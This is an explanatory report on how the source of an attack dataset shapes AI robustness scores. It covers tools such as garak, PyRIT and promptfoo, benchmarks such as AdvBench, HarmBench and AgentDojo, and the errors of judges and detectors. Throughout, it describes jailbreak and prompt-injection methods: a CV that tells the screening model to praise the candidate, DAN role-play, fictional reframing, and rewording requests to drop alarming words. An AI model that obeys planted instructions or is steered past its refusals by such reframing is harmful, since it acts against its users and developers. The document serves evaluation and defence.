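# How the source of an attack dataset affects measured AI robustness

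## What a robustness score measures and where its attacks come from

An AI system's robustness is its ability to keep behaving as its developer intended when someone tries to make it misbehave. Testers usually measure the robustness of systems built on large language models (LLMs), such as chatbots and AI agents, by sending them an attack set, which is a fixed collection of hostile inputs. The share of these inputs that succeed is the attack success rate (ASR). Developers publish ASRs when they release a model, and researchers use them to argue that a new defence works better than an old one.

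An attack success rate (ASR) depends as much on the attacks as on the model. Attacks may come from testing software, researchers' lists, or people competing for prizes. An attack set's provenance is who or what produced it, against which system, under what rules, and with what filtering. Two testers whose sets differ in provenance can report ASRs of 6% and 36% for the same model without either making a mistake.

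### Kinds of attack

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a film studio might train its chatbot never to reveal a film's ending. A user who gets the ending by asking for a bedtime story with the same plot has jailbroken the chatbot, even though the result is harmless.

A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In a direct injection, the attacker types the text in. *SoK* (2024), an overview of attacks on LLMs, gives the example of a user who tells a translation app to forget its directions and produce a silly phrase. In an indirect injection, the text sits in data that the model reads. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) described this possibility when most work assumed that the attacker was the person typing. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*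 (2025) gives the example of an employer who asks a model to summarise a candidate's strengths and weaknesses from a CV that contains a line telling the model to call this candidate the best fit. Indirect injection also scales well, since one doctored email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that summarises it (Anthropic's *System Card* for its model Claude Fable 5.1, 2026).

Writers do not always distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injections. For example, *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (Mao, Cui and colleagues, 2025) classifies an attack as a jailbreak when it makes a shopping agent deliver 10 bananas to a user who asked for 20 apples. By the definitions above, this is closer to a prompt injection, since the user asked for nothing forbidden.

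Either kind of attack can be static or adaptive. *RAISED* (2026) defines a static attack as one in which the attacker chooses the text independently of the defended model. For example, an applicant might paste the same line from a web forum into every CV. In an adaptive attack, the attacker queries the model repeatedly and revises the text based on its responses. An applicant with a copy of the employer's screening tool could do this by rewording the line until the tool gives a glowing summary.

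Scoring also depends on judges and detectors. A judge decides whether an attack succeeded. For the shopping agent, a short program that checks the cart for bananas would be enough, but judges can also be people, other LLMs, or lists of keywords. A detector is a classifier that flags inputs as attacks before the model acts on them, such as a filter that holds back any CV that seems to contain instructions.

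### Attempts and goals

There are two ways to compute an attack success rate (ASR). The per-attempt rate is the fraction of attempts that succeed. The per-goal rate is the fraction of the attacker's goals that are achieved, where a goal counts as achieved if at least one of K attempts at it succeeds. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is misleading, because an "attack" success rate in the jailbreak literature is usually a fraction of goals rather than attempts.

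The two can lie very far apart. If every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, and the attempts are independent, then all K of them fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K.

With p = 0.01, this is 1% for one attempt and about 10% for ten. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) extends the same example to 90 attempts, where it reaches about 60%. At 392 attempts it is 98%, although the model and the attack are the same throughout.

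Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published study in which a new jailbreak method scored 0.89 against a version of Llama 2 and an older method scored 0.31. The new method was scored on the best of 392 responses per goal, while the older one had only a single response. The new method may still be better, but we can't tell from these scores.

Which form is better depends on the attacker. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) counts an attacker as successful if any attack gets through, which suits an attacker who can keep trying. Someone who sends a thousand identical emails gets only one attempt per inbox, so the per-attempt rate is more natural there, and a rate of 1% means about ten hijacked agents.

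Anthropic reports both forms together. In one test of coding agents, an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Against Claude Opus 5, 2.68% of attempts succeeded, and 27 of the 40 scenarios had at least one success. The formula would predict at least one success in more than 99% of scenarios. It overshoots because scenarios differ in difficulty, with a few yielding many successes and others none. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for an older model of 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63% at a hundred. The formula again overshoots, predicting 38% at ten and 99% at a hundred. An adaptive attacker also breaks the formula's assumptions, because it learns from each failure and so raises p with further attempts.

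The average success rate per attempt is not enough to calculate how often at least one of several attempts will succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues showed this by sampling Llama 2 repeatedly under 49 different settings. As the temperature (which controls how random the output is) rose, the rate of at least one success in 49 tries climbed, while the per-attempt rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures. More randomness gave a small chance of success to requests that previously had almost no chance, and lowered the chance for many others.

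### What the judge adds

All of this assumes that the judge's verdicts are correct. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight jailbreak methods against three small open models and scored them in several ways. Translating requests into less common languages had an ASR of 96.0% when the judge counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and 2.7% when an LLM judged how specific and convincing the answers were. For one of the models, 31 of the 50 final answers only translated the request back into English. The study did not validate the LLM judge independently, so the 2.7% figure may be inaccurate, but the 96.0% figure clearly does not measure how often the models gave harmful help.

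A judge that is equally accurate on two systems can still make them look different. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it recognises, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. If the true success rate is α, the expected ASR is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have α = 50%, with a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The measured ASRs are 60% and 46%, because the judge's TPR and FPR are 90% and 30% on the first system and 76% and 16% on the second.

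### Scores for detectors

The same two rates apply to a detector's inputs. The true-positive rate is the share of attacks it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs it flags. Most detectors give each input a score, and the operator picks the threshold above which an input counts as an attack. A detector that flags everything has a perfect true-positive rate, so that rate means little alone. Testers therefore often fix the false-positive rate, commonly at 1%, and report the true-positive rate, or detection rate, at the matching threshold. For example, a filter that flags 10 of 1,000 honest CVs and 150 of 200 doctored ones has a 75% detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate.

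Even at a 1% false-alarm rate, false alarms can far outnumber caught attacks when attacks are rare. Among 100,000 CVs of which 100 are doctored, this filter would catch 75 and raise 999 false alarms. The threshold also depends on which honest inputs the tester used to set it. A filter tuned on CVs may well flag far more than 1% of instruction manuals, which are full of commands.

An attack that a detector misses doesn't necessarily succeed, because the model behind the detector may ignore it. That is why Anthropic reports attack success rates (ASRs) with its detectors on and off. It calls these detectors "prompt injection probes", but they are unrelated to the probes in testing software. In the coding test, turning them on reduced the share of attempts that succeeded against Opus 5 from 2.68% to 0.39%, and the number of scenarios in which an attack succeeded from 27 to 11.

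### A score is an average over a mix

An attack set usually contains several kinds of attack, and a model may resist one kind much better than another. The overall ASR is the average of the success rates for each kind, weighted by that kind's share of the set. For example, a hypothetical set might contain templates that have circulated for years and requests tailored to the task. Against Model A, 2% of the templates and 40% of the tailored requests succeed. Against Model B, the rates are 10% and 20%.

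| Mix of the attack set | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% templates, 10% tailored | 5.8% | 11% |
| Half and half | 21% | 15% |
| 10% templates, 90% tailored | 36.2% | 19% |

Although both models are the same in every row, Model A's score rises sixfold across the table, and the "safer" model switches between the first row and the second.

Published averages also hide differences between types of agent. On a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, Claude Fable 5.1 had an overall ASR of 1.0% when the attacker got 15 attempts. Anthropic breaks this down into 4.1% for agents that operate a graphical interface, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for other tool use. For a company that wants the model to operate desktop software, 4.1% is the relevant figure. The overall ASR would have been at most 0.3% if the benchmark had left out graphical interfaces.

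A score on an attack set predicts a system's performance against real attackers if the set's mix of attacks resembles theirs. Otherwise, the attack success rate can still be a rough ceiling on real attackers' success rate if the set's attacks are at least as hard to resist and come with at least as many attempts. Both conditions are hard to establish. Anthropic argues that its coding test gives such a ceiling because its attacker trained on the test scenarios and had 200 attempts at each, whereas real attackers typically do not know the target deployment and risk detection with each attempt.

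But a ceiling depends on how strong the attacker is. Gray Swan later trained a stronger attacker and ran it on the same 40 scenarios. The per-attempt ASR rose from 9.26% to 56.87% for Fable 5.1 and from 2.68% to 90.93% for Opus 5, so the order of the two models reversed, as in the made-up table. A safety filter diverted most of Fable 5.1's requests to an older model, and every successful attack came through that older model, so the figures compare products more than bare models. Even so, no one could have predicted Opus 5's second score from its first.

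### Three sources and a yardstick

Framework probes are attack inputs that come with a testing tool, such as garak, PyRIT or promptfoo, or that the tool generates. The tool's developers write them, often from published templates and usually without a specific target in mind. Some tools can also have a model write new attacks based on a description of the tester's system. Filtering tends to be light, so a template can stay in the collection long after it has stopped working on current models.

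Researchers produce curated sets, mostly to compare models or defences in a paper. They write the items, borrow them from earlier work or have a model draft them, then select items to cover the topics they want. AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, is one such set. The items may target models that were current at the time, or no particular model. Later users do not always treat a curated set as its makers intended. *AgentDojo* (2024) describes its test environment for LLM agents as a framework for others to fill with new and adaptive attacks, "not meant to be a static benchmark". *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) nevertheless uses AgentDojo's built-in attacks as its static test, though it also adds adaptive attacks of its own.

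Competition attacks come from people in a public game or prize contest, such as the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. Contestants target particular models and can revise after each failure, so the attacks start out adaptive. They become static when an organiser saves them and replays them elsewhere. Organisers can also filter the attacks heavily. For its benchmark, Gray Swan removed duplicates and kept 1,804 attacks that transferred well between models, which presumably makes the set harder than the raw submissions.

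The standard of comparison for all of these is the attacks recorded in deployment, meaning what people have actually sent to systems in use. A robustness score is supposed to measure how well a system resists those attacks. The standard is imperfect because a log of attacks contains only what somebody recognised as an attack.

### Too safe or too weak

An attack set can make a system look either more or less safe than it is. The system looks too safe when the set's attacks are easier than the ones it will meet in use. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) re-tested 12 published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates (ASRs) near zero. Adaptive attacks, some automated and some by people, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* found a similar but smaller gap, with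 ASRs of up to 50% for defences that had done well on static attacks. Part of that gap comes from selection, because its adaptive tests used 40 cases chosen for being vulnerable. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) treats non-adaptive attacks as useful for little more than a baseline.

Running an adaptive attack does not always prevent this error. *RAISED* tested one that learns from its successes, but it never succeeded against most combinations of model and defence. *RAISED* does not count this as evidence of robustness, which seems right because the attack had no signal to improve from.

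An attack set makes a system look too weak when it counts harmless behaviour as failure. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly forbidden requests on which models were counted as failing 31% to 52% of the time with no attack applied. Some of the requests were for harmless help, for example tips on using dating apps for adults. Of the ten requests under political activities, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two plainly acceptable. Attacks from competitions can also make a system look too weak. Models that were targets in a contest tend to do worse on the attacks it produced, because contestants tailored the attacks to them, so Anthropic now leaves such models out of its comparison.

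The same attack set can contain both errors, with stale templates lowering the score and harmless requests raising it. Reading the requests will usually reveal the harmless ones, but testing whether the attacks are too easy requires trying stronger ones on the system.

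## Running the built-in probes of a testing framework

A tester without an attack set can install a testing framework and run its built-in attacks, called probes. One widely used framework is garak, a free tool from the chip maker NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* lists more than 190 probes in version 0.18.0, covering jailbreaks, prompt injection, leaked training data, false claims and other failures.

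### How garak runs a scan

Suppose the film studio with the secretive chatbot wants to scan it with *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024). A "generator" passes prompts to the chatbot and returns its replies. It can wrap a bare model or a whole application, including its filters. A probe sends prompts, sometimes thousands, designed to cause one kind of failure. For example, the "Do Anything Now" (DAN) probes send instructions to play a character who has no rules. Optional "buffs" alter the prompts before they reach the chatbot, for instance by translating them. By default garak collects five replies to each prompt, because replies vary.

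A judge, which garak calls a "detector", then scores each reply. It examines the model's output rather than screening its input. Many detectors search for keywords, such as the name of the DAN character. Others are trained classifiers, and one checks whether a software package the model recommended exists.

Garak's report gives a success rate for each pair of probe and judge, with a log of every prompt and reply and a separate log of the hits. Garak's *Reporting* describes a per-attempt rate and hit@k, a per-goal rate that treats each prompt as a goal and k replies as the attempts. Garak also grades each result from 1 to 5, partly by comparison with other recently tested models. It can reduce a scan to one number, but garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* calls relying on that number instead of the full report "a security risk - without exceptions".

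### How PyRIT and promptfoo differ

Microsoft's PyRIT centres on attacks that a model writes during the test. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) describes a multi-turn loop in which the tester gives an attacker LLM a goal, such as getting the chatbot to reveal an ending. The attacker sends a message, and another LLM scores the reply and decides whether to continue the conversation. "Converters" can also translate or encode the messages. The tester has to choose and combine these parts, so PyRIT is more of a toolkit than a ready-made test. It has become more similar to garak, though. According to Rubinlake's *PyRIT Assess*, version 1.0.0 of July 2026 added techniques taken from garak, and version 1.1.0 followed in September.

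Promptfoo works from a configuration file. According to *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026), the file names the system under test and defines the test cases, plugins generate attacks, and an automated grader scores the replies. This makes it easy to repeat a test whenever the application changes, although the new attacks may differ from the last batch unless the tester saved that batch.

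### Which attacks are new

NVIDIA describes garak as combining static, dynamic and adaptive probes. Many send a fixed list of prompts in order. The attack-generation probe, by contrast, uses a model trained on conversations that led to failures to send the target messages and adapt them to its replies. NVIDIA's *Probe Reference* lists this probe among the defaults and gives its goal as making the target produce toxic text.

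The name of a probe is a poor guide to whether it adapts. For example, the search method GCG optimises a string of characters to add to a request, and another, TAP, has an attacker model try many rewordings and drop the weak ones. But the sample configuration in NVIDIA's *Create an Auditor Configuration* uses "cached" versions of both, which replay the results of earlier searches. garak's "adaptive_attacks" module combines templates with a stored list of requests. BEAST, a probe based on another search method, is inactive by default.

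Garak includes two mock targets, one that returns nothing and one that repeats the prompt. Testers can run a probe against both to check whether it adapts to replies. If it sends the same prompts to each, it probably doesn't. A mock target is also a quick way to extract a probe's prompts. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) used the target that returns nothing with garak 0.15.0 and obtained 5,968 prompts from just two families of probes, without querying a real model.

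### Large counts from few ideas

Few of those thousands of prompts are likely to be separate ideas, because frameworks often build prompts by combining parts. In the case of a doctored CV, the parts might be:

- a template, which is the trick for getting the model to treat the planted text as an instruction;
- a payload, which is what the attacker wants done, such as recommending the candidate;
- a data prompt, which is the ordinary text around it.

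Munirathinam combined 5 templates, 8 types of payload and 5 data prompts from an academic benchmark, for a total of 200 attacks. Adding either a sixth template or a sixth data prompt would raise the count to 240, but only the template would add a new way of attacking.

The results also depended heavily on the template. A detector based on text patterns caught 128 of the 200 attacks, including all 80 from the two templates that contain an explicit command to ignore the model's instructions and 40% of the 120 from the other three. The effective sample size (the number of independent attacks that would provide the same information) is therefore well below 200.

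Advertised totals are hard to compare for the same reason. Garak counts probes, each of which may hold one prompt or thousands. Augustus (2026), another scanner, advertises more than 210 "adversarial attacks".

### A garak comparison of reasoning models

Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin (2025), in *Weakest Link in the Chain*, used garak to test whether models that reason step by step before answering are easier to attack. They compared three pairs of models from the DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama families, each with one reasoning and one non-reasoning model. They ran 35 probes on all six models and collected three replies to each prompt. On average, attacks succeeded 42.51% of the time against the reasoning models and 45.53% against the non-reasoning models.

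| Category | Probes | Non-reasoning | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN role-play | 17 | 37.6% | 41.5% |
| Prompt injection | 6 | 67.4% | 58.2% |
| Requests for malware | 4 | 84.4% | 65.5% |
| Code that runs in a reader's browser | 4 | 33.1% | 4.4% |
| Terminal control codes | 2 | 49.4% | 53.2% |
| Adversarial suffix | 1 | 7.7% | 29.9% |
| TAP | 1 | 30.8% | 63.0% |

The overall advantage of reasoning models depends on how many probes garak has in each category. If all seven categories count equally, the averages are 45.1% for reasoning models and 44.4% for the others, so the order reverses. Neither weighting is obviously right, and a gap this small probably shouldn't influence the choice of model.

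The larger gaps in single categories are more interesting, but some are based on little data. The TAP success rates for individual models, such as 3.7% and 81.5%, are all multiples of 1/27, which suggests that the test used nine fixed prompts with three replies each, rather than a fresh search against each model. The paired models also differ in ways other than reasoning. In the Llama pair, for example, the non-reasoning model has 70 billion parameters and the reasoning model has 49 billion.

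### How often the judges are wrong

All these figures rely on garak's own judges. Brokman and colleagues tested the judges of four open-source scanners in 2024: garak, PyRIT, Giskard and CyberSecEval. They ran the scanners against four models and labelled more than a thousand replies by hand. The highest error rate in detecting successful attacks was 37%, in garak. PyRIT and Giskard, which used LLMs as judges, were the most reliable.

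Some of the judges' errors were trivial. One of garak's judges missed a successful attack because it required a colon after the character's name. A keyword judge in Giskard counted the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal when the model was announcing that it would produce unethical content. LLM judges made different mistakes. PyRIT's judge labeled a reply safe because it contained a refusal, even though it also contained the harmful answer.

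These versions are now old, but *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems in a newer test, which ran 25 categories of garak attacks on GPT-5-mini, Command A and Mistral Small. All three models are well behind the strongest of late 2026. In 22 categories, garak's default judge and an LLM judge disagreed on more than 5% of the replies. The paper used a third model, which agreed with a human on 93% of a sample of 200 replies, to decide which judge was right. Across the 22 categories, the default judges were right 72% of the time and the LLM judge 89%.

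In some categories garak's judges were much worse than guessing, with an accuracy of 20.7% on requests for malware and 2.0% on misleading claims. An accuracy of 2.0% presumably reflects a different definition of success rather than random mistakes. The malware figure also casts doubt on the malware row in the table above, since Krishna and colleagues used garak's scoring too, though perhaps in a different version. However, keyword judges did better than the LLM judge in four categories, including one that checks whether the model reproduces text from its training data.

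Garak's developers now test some of its judges on labelled replies and publish the results, as garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* explains. Garak uses the measured error rates to adjust the confidence intervals in its reports. For untested judges, it calculates the intervals as if the judge made no errors.

### When built-in probes are useful

A scan is cheap. Erez and colleagues paid less than $15 for the target's replies in a scan with up to 100 prompts per category. Using an LLM judge for every category added $5.25. Replacing only the few worst judges with LLMs cost 15 cents and raised accuracy from 72% to about 82%.

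Static probes are also repeatable, which makes them good for catching known flaws that return. If the studio's chatbot resists all the DAN prompts in March and fails 12% of them after an update in April, the update probably weakened it. The age and similarity of the prompts matter little here because the studio is comparing two versions of the same chatbot.

The comparison only works if the studio uses the same version and settings of garak each time. According to garak's documentation, no score is stable over time, and the overall score will most likely get worse with newer versions. Rubinlake's *Garak Assess* lists three releases between May and September 2026. It might make sense to keep one version for tracking changes and run the latest one separately for new attacks.

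Built-in probes can also go beyond known prompts. Garak's attack-generation probe and PyRIT's multi-turn attacks respond to the target, so they may find failures that nobody has written down. These attacks are harder to repeat exactly because the conversation can differ each time.

### Public attacks and uneven probes

The main weakness of static probes is that everyone can read them, including the developers of the models under test. Derczynski and colleagues themselves worry about defenders who work to score well on known attacks without caring whether the protection generalises. Training on known attacks is a reasonable way to defend against them, and some tools encourage it. For example, the platform that Dheekonda and colleagues describe exports successful jailbreaks in a format suitable for further training. But once a model has trained on a set of prompts, its score on them is little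 evidence of how well it resists other attacks.

Some old attacks still work, however. DAN jailbreaks were circulating by 2023, yet garak's judges scored about 40% of attempts as successful on the open models in the 2025 comparison. A high success rate on old prompts is a bad sign for a model, but a low rate is hard to interpret.

Another problem is that a pooled rate mostly reflects whichever probe has the most prompts. In the 2024 comparison by Brokman and colleagues, 2,852 of garak's 3,947 prompts were in one category, "context and continuation", which tests for biases about ethnicity, gender, sexual orientation and religion. The last two rows below follow from their figures.

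| Category | Prompts | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 802 | 39% | 55% |
| Gradient-based attacks | 41 | 36% | 50% |
| Harmful code | 252 | 46% | 65% |
| Context and continuation | 2,852 | 21% | 11% |
| All prompts pooled | 3,947 | 26% | 24% |
| Average of the four categories | | 35% | 45% |

GPT-4o did worse in three of the four categories but had the better pooled rate, because the largest category outweighed the rest. The judges' margins of error were around 11 to 17 points in the three largest categories, so even the models' ranking within a category is uncertain.

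Garak gives each group the lowest grade in it instead of pooling the grades into an average, so a large, easy probe can't hide a serious failure. This also means that a single faulty judge can lower the whole group's grade.

### Frameworks run by agents

In some newer frameworks, an LLM agent chooses and runs the attacks. Microsoft (2025) offers one built on PyRIT. In another, from Dheekonda and colleagues at the security firm Dreadnode, the tester describes the goal in ordinary language, and the agent picks from more than 45 attack methods and 450 "transforms", such as translation or a role-play wrapper.

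In a test on Llama 4 Scout with 68 harmful goals, three attack methods and five transform settings, the agent carried out 674 attacks with 7,727 trials in about three hours, without anyone writing code. The headline success rate of 85% matches 573 "findings" out of 674 attacks, but only 401 attacks (59.5%) were full jailbreaks and 20 were partial ones. The other 152 findings therefore seem to be refusals, and 152 is also the number of findings with low severity. The same model served as both attacker and judge, which is another reason for caution.

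Agents help with the problem of public prompts. The three methods in this test revise their wording in response to the target, with about 11 trials per attack on average, so a developer can't train on the exact prompts in advance. However, the methods are public and the goals came from a public dataset, so a developer could prepare for both.

It is less clear that agents choose attacks well, because Dheekonda and colleagues did not compare the agent's choices with those of human experts. An agent may also choose different attacks for two models, and the difference between their scores would then partly reflect the difference in attacks. Dheekonda and colleagues say testers can reproduce the findings by running the workflow from code, which would help with this problem. They also recommend that people review the findings, because LLM judges can still misclassify replies or exaggerate their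 severity.

### What a clean scan shows

If garak finds nothing, its judges detected no failures in the replies to these particular prompts. This is good evidence against some well-known flaws, provided that the judges for those probes are accurate. It is weaker evidence against flaws that appear only occasionally. A prompt that works one time in ten has a 59% chance of producing no failures in five replies.

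A clean result can also mean that the test didn't work. If the connection fails or the target returns nothing usable, there may be no replies to score. garak excludes replies it can't score from the rate and counts them separately, so it is worth checking that count before trusting a clean result. It is also worth reading a sample of the replies that passed, since that is the only way to notice successful attacks that the judge missed.

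A clean scan also doesn't cover rules specific to one application. A general-purpose probe is unlikely to check whether the studio's chatbot gives away the ending of an unreleased film. To test that, the studio could write its own garak probe and judge, or give PyRIT's attacker model the goal of finding out the ending.

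## Using an attack set curated by researchers

To compare its chatbot with published results, a studio needs the attack set used to produce them, which is usually curated. Researchers use "attack set" for two kinds of dataset. AdvBench, HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT are lists of harmful requests. Each item states what an attacker wants, and the tester has to supply the attack. BIPIA, InjecAgent and AgentDojo also contain the wording of attacks. For the studio, a list of requests would include a plain request for the ending, and a set with attack wording would include the request for a bedtime story with the same plot.

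The same list can therefore produce very different scores. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdvBench and the search method GCG. GPT-4 complied with 8.0% of 388 AdvBench requests sent as written. It complied with 46.9% when the researchers tried several of GCG's optimised strings on each request and counted a success if any of them worked. Both figures are success rates on AdvBench, but only the second measures resistance to an attack.

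### The descendants of AdvBench

To build AdvBench, Zou and colleagues wrote 50 harmful requests by hand and had an "uncensored" model write the rest. In each round, the model saw five of the handwritten examples and wrote ten more. This method is quick, but a model that has just read five examples tends to write more of the same. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, counted only 58 different requests in AdvBench.

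Mazeika and colleagues wrote HarmBench's 510 requests themselves. Two of the colleagues, Andy Zou and Zifan Wang, had also worked on AdvBench. The requests consist of 200 "standard" ones, 100 for copyrighted text, 100 that come with a passage of context and 110 that come with an image. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) provides a smaller list for faster tests, with ten requests in each of ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies. StrongREJECT (2024) comes with a judge that scores whether the model refused and how specific and convincing its answer is. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) found 25 AdvBench requests in StrongREJECT.

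| List | Requests | Debt to earlier lists |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 500 in the paper, 520 in later counts | None |
| HarmBench | 510 | 200 modelled on AdvBench and a 2023 competition |
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 18 from AdvBench, 27 from HarmBench or the same competition |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 25 from AdvBench |

Because the four lists share this origin, low scores on all of them are not four independent pieces of evidence. A developer who trains a model to refuse AdvBench requests will also improve its score on the other lists, even if the training doesn't generalise at all.

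The origin of a request can also affect how often attacks succeed. Chao and colleagues ran four attacks on four models and reported the results separately for borrowed and new requests. One attack, PAIR, has a model revise its prompts in response to the target's replies. Against the open model Vicuna, it succeeded on 83% of the AdvBench requests and 58% of the new ones. Across the 16 combinations of model and attack, the success rate on new requests was lower than on AdvBench requests in ten, higher in two and equal in four. Chao and colleagues think the rates differ because the new requests cover a different mix of topics. Their explanation seems plausible, but there were only 18 AdvBench requests, so each one changes the AdvBench success rate by more than five percentage points.

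### Sets that include the attack wording

BIPIA (2023), from researchers at Microsoft and two universities, tests indirect prompt injection. It plants instructions in emails, web pages, tables, news articles and code, mostly from existing datasets. Its test portion has 86,250 prompts, made by combining a much smaller number of planted instructions with many ordinary texts and several positions in each text.

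InjecAgent (2024), from the University of Illinois, pairs 17 user tasks with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 test cases. In each case, an agent reads an attacker instruction planted in a tool's output. GPT-4 drafted the cases and the researchers revised them. The tools come from ToolEmu, an earlier test environment. A second version of the dataset adds the same stock phrase to every attacker instruction to make it more forceful.

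AgentDojo has 97 user tasks, such as managing a calendar or paying a bill, and 629 pairings of a user task with an attacker's goal. Testers can replace the attack wording separately, which matters because wording goes out of date faster than goals do. In five years, an attacker will still want an agent to send money to the wrong account, but the phrase that works today may no longer work. Researchers who replaced AgentDojo's built-in attacks with adaptive ones have had much more success.

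Results on these sets are also easier to judge than results on the lists of requests. In AgentDojo, a program can check whether the money left the account, so nobody has to decide whether an answer was harmful enough to count.

### How HarmBench responded to earlier faults

By early 2024, papers on automated attacks were almost impossible to compare. Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine test setups in earlier work, and few papers had compared the same methods. The length at which testers cut off the model's reply could change the ASR by up to 30% with the keyword judges then in use. HarmBench fixes this length at 512 tokens (words or parts of words).

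Many earlier lists also included requests that have ordinary uses. For example, a criminal might want code that encrypts files, but people who write security software need it too, so AI developers are unlikely to train a model to refuse that request. To keep such requests out, Mazeika and colleagues began with a summary of the usage policies of four AI companies and wrote requests that would break laws or widely held norms. They then revised the list several times, removing or changing requests that many people might make for innocent reasons.

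HarmBench was also meant to contain requests for which a model would be more useful than a search engine. One of its researchers tried to fulfil 20 random requests from each of several sets using Google, and succeeded for 50% of those from AdvBench and none of the HarmBench requests that come with context. This was a small test by one person, and it covered only the part of HarmBench written to be hard to search for. The 200 standard requests may not be much harder to fulfil with a search engine than AdvBench's.

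AdvBench's keyword judge was another problem because it counts almost any reply without a refusal phrase as a success. When Mazeika and colleagues gave it harmless paragraphs unrelated to the request, it was right only 28% of the time. Their own judge, a fine-tuned Llama 2, was right 98% of the time. On real replies, it matched human labels 93% of the time, compared with 70% for the keyword judge. Chao and colleagues later found a similar gap on 300 replies, with 56% agreement for the keyword judge and 91% for Llama 3 70B.

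HarmBench's judge counts a clear attempt as a success even if the result doesn't work, such as malicious code with a bug in it. This separates a model's willingness from its ability, which is sensible when comparing safety training. StrongREJECT's scoring better reflects actual harm, since an attacker gains little from a vague answer. A less capable model can therefore look vulnerable on HarmBench and robust on StrongREJECT even when the requests are the same.

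### What careful curation adds

When researchers state their selection criteria, a tester can decide whether the list suits their system. The studio can see from HarmBench's categories that it covers copyrighted books and lyrics but not unreleased films. A framework's collection of probes may not follow comparable criteria.

Curators can also control how much each topic counts. Garak's pooled rate in the 2024 comparison of scanners mostly reflected a single category, whereas in JailbreakBench every category makes up a tenth of the list. Equal weighting may not suit a particular product, but it is deliberate, and a tester can easily change it.

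JailbreakBench also pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, it pairs a request for help setting up a fake charity with one about real cases of charity fraud. Researchers can use the harmless requests to identify a chatbot that gets a perfect ASR of zero by refusing everything.

A fixed list of requests lets researchers compare many attacks and models. Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences, and found that no attack worked well on every model and no model resisted every attack. They would have struggled to show this by combining results from papers that used different requests, judges and reply lengths.

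Finally, anyone can check a public list for faults. Readers found most of the known problems with AdvBench this way, including the one described next.

### Alarming words in the requests

Golchin and Wetter, of the data company Labelbox, noticed that AdvBench and HarmBench repeat the same alarming words. Some refer openly to crime, while others, such as "without getting caught", are suspicious only in context. They suspected that models were refusing requests because of these words rather than the requests' purpose.

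To test this, they had GPT-5.1 rewrite each request without the alarming words. GPT-5.1 also moved requests into invented settings, such as a game, and was supposed to keep the original aim and all the relevant details. They removed near-copies from AdvBench, and dropped the requests in StrongREJECT that also appear in AdvBench. They then ran both versions of the remaining requests on ten models for each list.

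| List | Requests used | Mean ASR, original | Mean ASR, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.86% | 87.54% |
| HarmBench (standard) | 200 | 10.55% | 79.10% |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.54% | 88.06% |

The models' ranking also changed. On HarmBench, GPT-4o tied for the lowest compliance rate on the original requests (0.5%) but had the highest on the rewritten ones (89%). After GPT-5.1 revised the failed requests for a few more rounds, every model's compliance rate reached at least 90% on each list it was tested on.

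Golchin and Wetter conclude that refusals depend largely on alarming words, and that the lists therefore make models look safer than they are. But their experiment both removed those words and moved the requests into a fictional setting. Fictional settings are an old jailbreak technique, as in the DAN role-play prompts, so some of the increase may come from the fiction rather than the missing words. Separating the two effects would require two more versions of each request, one with the alarming words in a fictional setting and one without them in a real setting.

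The rewritten requests may also not ask for the same harm as the originals. A bedtime story with the same plot gives away the ending as well as a direct answer does, but a plan for a crime in an invented world may leave out what a real criminal would need. Golchin and Wetter tried to account for this in their scoring. Their judge compared each reply with the original aim and counted a rewritten request as a success only if the reply was both unsafe and practical in the real world. They scored the original requests on safety alone, so the extra condition made it harder for the rewritten requests to succeed by comparison.

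However, the judge was also GPT-5.1, the model that had done the rewriting. To validate the judge, three human experts rated 100 replies, and it agreed with their majority on 90% of the safety ratings and 94% of the practicality ratings. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because most replies fell into one class. If 88% of the sampled replies were unsafe, a judge that called everything unsafe would have agreed with the experts 88% of the time. The experts also agreed with each other on only 77% of the practicality ratings, so whether a reply would be useful in the real world is partly subjective.

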